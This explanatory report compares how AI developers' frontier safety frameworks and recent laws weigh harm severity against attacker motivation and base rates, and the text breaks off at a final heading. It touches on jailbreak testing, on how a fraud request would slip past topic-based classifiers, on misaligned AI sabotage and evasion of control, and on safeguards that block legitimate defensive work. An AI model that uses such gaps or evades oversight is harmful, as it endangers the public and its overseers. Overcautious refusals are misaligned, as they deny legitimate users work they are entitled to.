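# How frontier safety frameworks weight severity against actor motivation and base rates

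## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what do severity, motivation and base rate mean?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. It describes the harms the developer is most worried about, the model abilities that would make those harms easier to cause, the tests the developer will run for those abilities, and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

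### A short history

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first company policy was Anthropic's, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to September 19, 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

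Most of the others came after the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, as the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. Each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

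These policies began as voluntary promises, and governments have since built on them. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its first two and a half years with such a policy, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI among the rules that now call for such frameworks. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

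Outside reviewers have criticized the frameworks as weakly binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer versions were fuller but still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. The frameworks are therefore decent evidence of which harms developers have in mind, but weaker evidence of how they will behave under pressure.

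### How the if-then structure works

Nearly all of these documents rest on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. In the paper's example, a model could advise a malicious person so well that he had a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also guard the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone who holds them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, or even store it.

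This form is attractive because people can sign up to it without agreeing on when, or whether, such a model will arrive. It gives safeguards soon to those who expect the model soon, while committing those who think it will never arrive to little more than some tests.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it, and what the AI would contribute. It uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm, and sets an earlier "alert threshold" as a warning. The developer then tests its models, adds safeguards if one crosses the capability threshold, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

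OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have security controls, and must have protections against misuse working before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

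Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has proved harder than expected. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is released before the results arrive. Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It has also loosened its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

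A more basic limitation is that a capability threshold marks what a model could help somebody do, and capability is only the source of a risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and add that analyses based on capability often miss how attackers actually behave.

### The terms

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, measured in deaths, injuries or money. A warehouse fire that destroys $2 million of stock has a severity of $2 million, whether such fires happen weekly or once a century. The frameworks don't all use "severe" for the same amount of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the word for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators also includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

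Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen in a given period, such as a one-in-fifty chance that a river floods next year. A base rate is how often events of that kind have happened in the past, per year or per potential actor. If the river flooded four times in two centuries, its base rate is one flood every fifty years. The two numbers should be close for an undisturbed river, but if engineers build a dam upstream, the likelihood changes immediately while the base rate stays the same.

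The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that the frameworks must prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. When developers do quantify a risk, they often rely on experts rather than historical data. The Forum also holds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur. Historical data is still useful, however. Murray and colleagues start from base rates when they estimate risk without AI, and they use the lack of biological attacks in recent years to set an upper bound on that risk.

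Actor motivation is what an attacker wants, such as money, political effect, intelligence, revenge or mass death. A ransomware gang, for example, wants money, so it locks a company's files and sells the company the key.

Uplift is how much using a model increases an actor's speed, scale or chance of success. If 5 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The figure depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI.

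Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what other tools and models already make possible. If anyone can download a rival model that gives the same dangerous help, a new model may provide large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk. Murray and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for everything that language models add to a world without them. The narrower measure has a known weakness that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Each model in a series may add too little risk to cross any threshold, while the total keeps growing.

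Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. If a year has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 50% chance of one that kills 2, its expected harm is 10 + 1 = 11 deaths, even though exactly 11 deaths is not a possible outcome.

### Four factors

For deliberate misuse, expected harm breaks down into a product:

expected annual harm = number of potential actors × share who attempt × chance an attempt succeeds × damage per success

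This adapts a scheme from Murray and colleagues, who multiply the number of actors carrying out a type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Their first factor combines how many people could attack with the share who do. Splitting it in two makes motivation a separate factor. A potential actor here is anyone with access to the means, whatever their skill, and a person who tries three times in a year counts three times in the share of potential actors who try.

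Motivation mainly determines the second factor, though fear of prison and the resources an attempt takes also matter. If nobody wants a given outcome, the share is zero and so is the product, however capable the model is. Severity is the fourth factor. Motivation also has some influence on it, because someone who wants a ransom will choose different targets from someone who wants deaths.

Uplift mainly affects the third factor, and developers' tests try to measure this effect. Uplift can also raise the second factor. Someone who never tried because he expected to fail may try once a model makes success look possible, even if what he wants hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to allow for this when estimating the number of attackers. Other risk models leave it out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a hypothetical AI assistant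 is safe to release, estimates annual risk from the expected number of attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, the chance that each succeeds and the damage if it does. It assumes that the assistant can change the chance of success but not the number of attempts per year.

That assumption looks doubtful for cybercrime at least. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the scheme of Murray and colleagues to nine kinds of attack. The estimated risk was higher in seven of them when attackers used current AI, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the rise. AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage. The figures are tentative, and the study advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

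The product is exact only if each factor is measured among the people who remain after the previous one, so the third factor must be the chance of success among those who try. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 potential actors are experts who would succeed half the time, and the rest are novices who would succeed one time in a thousand. The average chance of success is about 0.6%. If only novices try, the true chance is 0.1%, and an analyst who used the average would overstate the harm sixfold. If only experts try, the true chance is 50%, and using the average would understate the harm by a factor of more than eighty. Analysts cannot learn which group will try by testing how much a model helps a typical novice or expert.

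### Two harms of equal size

Here are two invented harms, with the same million people able to attempt either.

| | Rare, severe attack | Frequent, mild fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Potential actors | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who attempt in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Damage per success | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $10 million |

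On average, the fraud succeeds a thousand times a year and the attack once in a thousand years. Each successful attack does a million times as much damage as a successful fraud, so the two cause the same average damage per year. A model that doubled the chance of success for both would add $10 million a year to the average damage from each.

The fraud total is easier to estimate than the attack total. A year of police reports might establish the fraud figure fairly well. For the attack, twenty years without a success would be 98% likely on the numbers above, and still about 82% likely if the share who attempt were ten times larger. That larger share would raise the expected harm from $10 million to $100 million a year. The share who attempt, the second factor, affects the total as much as the fourth factor does, and for rare attacks it is much harder to observe.

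### The question

The frameworks choose their harms largely by the fourth factor and set their thresholds largely by the third. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", which refers to their size, not their frequency. The second factor appears in places. Google says the historical incidence of related events can lead it to require stronger or weaker safeguards, and OpenAI says it estimates both probability and severity for most of the risks in its regulatory document.

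Even if the frameworks emphasize severity at the expense of how many people will actually try to cause harm, whether that is a mistake is a separate question. If most people who misuse AI want money, a policy built around mass death may focus on attackers who hardly exist while the harm from common crimes adds up. But a developer might reasonably concentrate on severity because nobody can confidently estimate the number of would-be mass killers, and a single error about them could do more harm than decades of fraud.

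## Which harms do the frameworks put in scope, and how do they decide?

Developers try to prevent many more harms than their frontier safety frameworks cover. A developer's usage policy may forbid scams, sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, and its safety staff routinely enforce those rules. The framework adds heavier testing for a short list of harms, and the developer may hold a model back because of them. Each developer draws up its own list, but most use similar criteria, few of which concern how many people want to cause the harm.

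### The industry's common tests

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' frameworks and named four features that make a risk suitable for inclusion in a framework. The model must add marginal risk, the harm must be severe and large in scale, the pathway to it must be credible, and it must happen so fast, or be so hard to reverse, that a developer would have little time to react.

The Forum sees agreement forming around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member covers at least two of them. The Forum adds that most countries already recognize these dangers, whereas views of other AI harms may vary by culture.

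Only one of the four features, credibility, concerns likelihood, and it is a weak requirement because the Forum accepts some unlikely risks as credible. The Forum warns developers against becoming too speculative, but the test sets no minimum rate or probability for including a scenario.

The way analysts look for threats also favors severe harms. They may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backward to how a model might help cause it. This selects for severity before they ask who would attempt it. Analysts may also start from a model's abilities and work forward to the harm, and the Forum recommends combining the two approaches. It also mentions studying how people use models after release, which would quickly reveal common crimes. But it suggests judging newly found risks by the same four features,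 so a crime that is merely common would not get onto the list.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has a more exact version of these tests in its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI tests for and prepares safeguards against in advance, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and frontier AI enables it.
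- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

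Three capabilities currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its five criteria. In its 2025 document, Meta considered whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added the requirement that it be measurable, which matters because a harm can be extremely severe but hard to test for. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in a "Research Category" for dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria. In its regulatory document, OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that building a weapon also involves physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material.

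Fraud is a useful test case for the criteria. Suppose a model lets gangs run investment scams with a hundredth of the staff they need now. The pathway is plausible, and researchers could run a trial to measure how often the model persuades volunteers to hand over money. The scams could also count as net new, because OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that were previously possible only at a higher cost.

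The severity criterion is hard for fraud to meet, because at $10,000 a victim, the gangs would need 20 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. It is also doubtful that fraud meets the last criterion. Each victim feels the loss at once and may never recover the money, but the total builds up over months, and banks, police and the developer can respond in the meantime.

A pathogen that could start a pandemic easily meets all five criteria. It would still meet them if the number of people who wanted to release one fell from a thousand to ten, because plausibility requires a causal pathway, and one person is enough to start it.

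OpenAI considers likelihood after it has chosen which harms to track. It describes the danger at its High threshold for biology as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. In cybersecurity, its concern at the High threshold is partly about frequency, namely the volume of existing attacks that a model could automate. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it evaluates how likely severe harm is in actual use. It has a reason not to rely too heavily on experience when choosing what to track, since a new risk may need strong safeguards before the harm has ever happened.

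### Where the severity line falls

Developers agree that harms must be severe to be in scope, but they differ widely on how severe. The Frontier Model Forum finds no standard figure among them and suggests tens of billions of dollars as the scale of economic damage. It compares this with the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of national emergencies, in which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

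OpenAI has two financial thresholds for harm: $1 billion in its regulatory document and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the second threshold is 200 times the first. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be well over the regulatory threshold, below the Forum's scale, and far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

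Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the words in their plain sense and handles statutory definitions in separate documents. The policy gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. Its most concrete benchmark is in the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse.

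A very high severity threshold helps a developer concentrate on a few dangers. It can also exclude harms that are enormous by the standards of crime or public safety.

### The legal definitions

The lower figures come from legislation. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident must also take one of three forms:

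- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The lower of OpenAI's two lines matches this law, and OpenAI's regulatory document also lists autonomous extortion and theft under loss of control.

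The oversight condition matters a great deal for profit-driven misuse. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages, reads the replies and decides whom to press for money is supervising the model, so the theft clause doesn't cover the scam, however much is stolen. The clause would cover a model that ran the whole scheme on its own, if a single incident caused enough damage.

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law.

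The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, rather than by a count of deaths or dollars. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. It also calls for estimates of how probable and severe the harm is.

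OpenAI's regulatory document has the same four categories, and the company is still working out how to assess the risk from one of them, manipulation. OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its Preparedness Framework has no comparable step for selecting harms, so legal requirements may have led OpenAI to weigh likelihood more openly.

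As GovAI notes, all three laws built on company frameworks, so the influence has run both ways. Companies and legislators did not arrive at the severity-first approach independently, so their shared use of it is weak evidence in its favor.

### What "single incident" leaves out

Suppose criminals use a model to commit 200,000 frauds in a year, and each costs its victim $10,000. The total is $2 billion, twice the damage threshold in California's definition. But if each fraud is a separate incident, each falls short of the threshold by a factor of 100,000, and committing more of them wouldn't change that. A single theft of $1.1 billion would meet the damage threshold, even though it costs little more than half as much as the frauds combined.

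Deaths are counted the same way. If a model helped 60 people commit 60 separate murders, the total would exceed 50, but each incident would involve only one death.

Legislators have good reasons to write a law like this. Investigators can usually establish whether one explosion or one outbreak killed more than 50 people. To establish that a model materially contributed to 200,000 frauds, they would have to examine many cases and work out what each criminal would have done without it. A rule based on annual totals would also cover almost any popular technology. Telephones and email carry billions of dollars' worth of fraud every year, and few people would call either a catastrophic risk. Legislators can also deal with common crimes through consumer protection and criminal law instead of safety frameworks.

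However, the rule depends on how people count incidents. If one automated operation defrauds 200,000 people in a weekend, a prosecutor could argue that it is a single incident, but that would be much harder to argue if 500 unconnected gangs defrauded the same people over a year. The victims lose the same amount in both cases, which differ only in how suddenly the fraud happens and how many criminals take part.

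OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not define severe harm as harm from a single incident. But it requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which has a similar effect because aggregate harm usually accumulates slowly.

### Anthropic's threat-model criteria

Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Another covers misaligned AI systems (those that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, and the last covers automated research and development. No threshold is specifically for fraud or cyberattacks. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the policy doesn't list tests for selecting harms, but it commits the company to explaining its choice of threats in periodic Risk Reports.

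The first of those, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), gives the criteria in an appendix. Anthropic prioritizes threats that could do great damage and are likely to do it. AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern.

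Anthropic's choice of which threats to cover can also depend on whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and on whether a threat would give early warning. It prefers prevention where warning is unlikely. It says concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than spreading its effort across many.

A footnote connects the first criterion to "expected" damages, Anthropic's term for expected harm. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates these damages and at other times reasons about them informally.

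Read literally, these criteria could rank a common crime above a rare catastrophe, because they explicitly include likelihood, give less weight to attacks that have rarely happened, and set no minimum size for a single incident. Anthropic's reasoning about particular threats shows why the list doesn't rank harms that way.

#### Known chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic keeps this threat on the list through the exception, because preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons. It admits that the methods for assessing this are very uncertain. It also acknowledges that such attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties, which ought to count against the threat under the historical check.

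A separate explanation from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, gives more reasons the past might mislead. DNA synthesis is getting cheaper, and standard reagent kits and laboratory machines are easier to obtain, so materials are less of an obstacle to attackers than they were. Models also lower the knowledge barrier. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target.

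These are reasons to think that more people could succeed. How many more would try is a separate empirical question, which we can't answer from falling laboratory costs.

Anthropic mainly argues that it doesn't need a precise answer, because the consequences of a biological attack make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are relatively few. Most of the estimates it cites for the cost of COVID-19 exceed $10 trillion. If a comparable pandemic cost $14 trillion, a model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year would add $1.4 billion to the expected annual damage. If it added only a 1 in 10 million chance, it would add $1.4 million. The argument is valid, but its strength depends on a probability, and Anthropic describes the likelihood of an attack only in words.

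Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological weapons partly because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, and the authorities could detect the campaign before it got that far. Anthropic therefore gives a harm lower priority when there is a chance to respond, even if the total damage is the same. The same reasoning would put fraud low on the list even if the total losses were very large.

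#### Novel weapons and sabotage

Severity matters even more for novel weapons. Anthropic says the threat requires a well-resourced group to try to design an unprecedented weapon, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. It considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Anthropic still prioritizes the threat because it believes the damage would exceed that of almost anything else it has considered. It adds that defenses against such weapons are hard to build and early warning is hard to get.

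Whether that applies the criteria well depends on what "highly unlikely" means. The phrase could describe an annual probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. A severe enough threat could deserve to rank first at one in a thousand but get very little attention at one in a billion.

Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace the rare experts whose absence currently holds back a well-resourced team. The policy's example is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the teams it covers are meant to be realistic for real attackers. This defines the attacker's resources more clearly, but the policy doesn't include an estimate of how many such teams exist or want a weapon.

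The February report contains one clear example of expected-harm reasoning, in its discussion of sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic says that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. For example, if the chance of the catastrophe were 2%, sabotage would add one percentage point. This lets Anthropic rank sabotage relative to other threats without stating absolute probabilities, though it would need them to compare sabotage with fraud.

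#### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, kept to the same subjects. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that offensive cyber operations have no chapter, rating or threshold of their own.

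The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic also takes a different position on cyberattacks when advising legislators. In a 2026 policy proposal, it lists offensive cyber operations as a priority catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

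In its August report, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because of a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Missing filters raise an attacker's chance of success, but they are not evidence that more people wanted to attack.

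### Google, Meta and the smaller frameworks

Google's framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment. The September 2025 version states its misuse thresholds in terms of additional expected harm at a severe scale, which brings probability into the thresholds themselves, at least in principle. Google also allows for historical incidence when it sets safeguards, which gives base rates a more definite role than they have at OpenAI. It doesn't give a formula for either step.

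Meta's 2025 framework is an exception to the usual scope because it listed large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome. Its cybersecurity risks included widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through long-running scams carried out at scale. For example, a model could run thousands of fake romances for months and steer each victim toward a bogus investment.

Meta included fraud using the four tests that OpenAI later adapted, so those tests don't force a developer to leave it out. Meta set no minimum in dollars and judged the combined damage from many scams as one outcome. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars makes fraud much harder to include on the same grounds. Meta included fraud because it could describe a plausible route to catastrophic damage, as it could for a biological weapon. Its choice didn't rest on an estimate of how many people commit fraud.

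xAI's framework of August 2025 used a line close to the legal ones. It focused on requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. "Non-trivial" screens out fantasies, but it doesn't require anyone to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten risk. The reference to cyberterrorism also narrows the field by motive, since a gang that wants a ransom is not usually a terrorist group.

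Nvidia and Cohere started from more conventional risk management. Nvidia's 2025 framework defined risk by an event's probability, its severity, and how well people could control or detect it. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, judged harms by their likelihood and severity in the settings where its customers use its models. Both approaches leave more room for ordinary harms than a test that begins with mass death. They are also easier for these companies to adopt, because a supplier that knows its customers can better predict how people will use its models than one with hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

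### Where likelihood enters

A developer can treat likelihood as a filter, excluding scenarios that couldn't realistically happen and treating the rest alike. If it treats likelihood as a weight, likelihood also affects priority among the remaining scenarios, so a threat that is ten times as likely as another gets more priority if the damage is equal. The table compares the documents on this point, using the 2025 versions for Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere.

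| Document | Severity line | Other main tests | Role of likelihood in choosing harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's four features | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Marginal risk, credibility, velocity and irreversibility | Filter |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Plausible, measurable, net new, instantaneous or irremediable | Filter; OpenAI weighs it later, when judging safeguards |
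| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Foreseeable and material risk | Filter for scope; weighed afterward for three of four categories |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No general figure; COVID-19 for novel weapons | Capability thresholds in four areas | Absent as a stated selection test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 Risk Report | High potential damage | Clear role for AI, check against history, early warning | Weighed, mostly informally |
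| Google | Severe scale, with no figure | Uplift | Weighed in principle, through expected harm |
| Meta | Catastrophic, with no figure | Plausible, net new, instantaneous or irremediable | Filter |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Filter |
| Nvidia | No fixed line | Ability to control or detect the event | Weighed |
| Cohere | No fixed line | How customers use the model | Weighed |

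The difference would matter in practice if better evidence about attackers arrived. If researchers showed convincingly that only a tenth as many people as developers feared would ever try to make a biological weapon, the scope under OpenAI's five criteria or Meta's four would not change, because the pathway would still exist. Under Anthropic's criteria, the expected damage would fall by about nine tenths, other things being equal, and the company would have a stated reason to reconsider its priorities. It might still rank biological weapons first, since the reduced expected damage could still exceed that of any other harm on its list. But to justify that ranking, Anthropic would need an estimate of how many people will try, and it has not published one.

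## What safeguards do frequent, profit-driven harms get in practice?

Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's has a capability threshold for fraud, so any protection against it has to come from outside the frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society for concerns its framework doesn't cover. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks but Anthropic does not, so comparing their safeguards against cyberattacks is a good test of how much inclusion in a framework matters.

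### Safeguards outside the framework

The first layer of safeguards is the model's own behavior. Anthropic trains its Claude models to avoid harmful and illegal content. It also runs classifiers on users' prompts, which are automated filters that each recognize a particular kind of content.

The second layer is enforcing the usage policy through warnings, suspensions and account closures. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

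Those figures show that enforcement outside the framework is very large in scale, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by type of harm, so we can't tell from them how much concerns fraud. Anthropic also bans people for reasons that have little to do with crime, such as using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. The number of banned accounts may be well above the number of banned people, since a scammer who loses one account can try to open another.

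To detect child sexual abuse material, Anthropic compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images and uses a separate classifier to find new ones. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases. No capability threshold covers this harm, which shows that a developer can build specialized detection for a common crime without one.

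The third layer is threat intelligence, in which investigators look for groups abusing the models, work out what they are doing, and cut them off. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and judges how much the AI helped by its effect on the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Associated Press (2026) reported that the company said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and had shared information with authorities, but this doesn't show how much activity the investigators missed. Much of this work starts only after somebody has begun to misuse a model, while a framework is meant to put safeguards in place beforehand.

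### What a place in the framework adds

A framework publishes thresholds, so outsiders know roughly which abilities will trigger stronger safeguards. Developers also have internal standards for ordinary harms. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on difficult conversations from real use and checks that their behavior meets what it calls its safety bar. But it doesn't publish a fraud score that would stop it from releasing a model.

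Decisions about the risks these frameworks cover also involve senior leaders, whereas banning a scammer's account normally doesn't. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

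The third difference is the power to delay a release, which is weaker at Anthropic than its thresholds might suggest. Anthropic firmly commits to delay only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause. For biological weapons, its main promise is to maintain or improve a set of safeguards.

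### Biology, cyberattacks and fraud compared

Developers don't publish how much they spend on preventing each harm or how many people work on it. The best available substitutes for those figures are the kinds of safeguard each harm gets and how those safeguards perform in tests. The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its Astra model in September. The table combines it with Anthropic's disclosures.

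| Safeguard | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published capability threshold | Both companies | OpenAI only | Neither |
| Dedicated real-time blocking | Both | Both | None described |
| Special access for vetted users | Both | Both | None described |
| Outsiders hired or paid to defeat the safeguards | Both | OpenAI | None described |
| Account enforcement | Both | Both | Both, under general usage rules |
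| Release gate | Both, though Anthropic's is weak | OpenAI by rule, Anthropic by choice | None published |

OpenAI's real-time blocking has two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model examines the content more closely against a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. A conversation about a fake investment scheme would normally not reach the second stage, because it concerns neither subject. It would be covered only by the model's training to refuse and whatever general enforcement OpenAI carries out. OpenAI does test how its models respond to requests to commit fraud, and reports that Astra behaves more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

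OpenAI reported refusal rates for some of these harms. It tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks that sought the most severe biological help and 91.5% of those that sought help with cyberattacks, compared with 10.3% and 59.0% for Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the attacks to defeat its earlier models. Astra also refused 98.3% of the severe requests involving violence, which isn't one of the framework's tracked categories. OpenAI reported no such figure for fraud, so we can't tell whether Astra resists jailbreaks seeking help with scams as well as it resists those seeking help with cyberattacks.

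Biology probably has stricter safeguards than fraud partly because legitimate requests are easier to identify in biology. Few people need help modifying a virus, and those who do can often prove they work at a laboratory. A fraudulent message can look almost identical to a real invoice or charity appeal. A filter strict enough to stop most scams would also hinder many honest people, who couldn't all apply for special access. Vetted-access programs exist mainly to relax restrictions that fraud-related requests don't face, so the lack of one for fraud is weak evidence of neglect.

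Strict blocking also stops some harmless requests, even in narrow fields. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The share of harmless requests let through fell from 99% for Sol to 95.3% for Astra.

Safeguards hinder legitimate work more in cybersecurity, where defenders often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test of this work, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders.

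### What the disclosed costs cover

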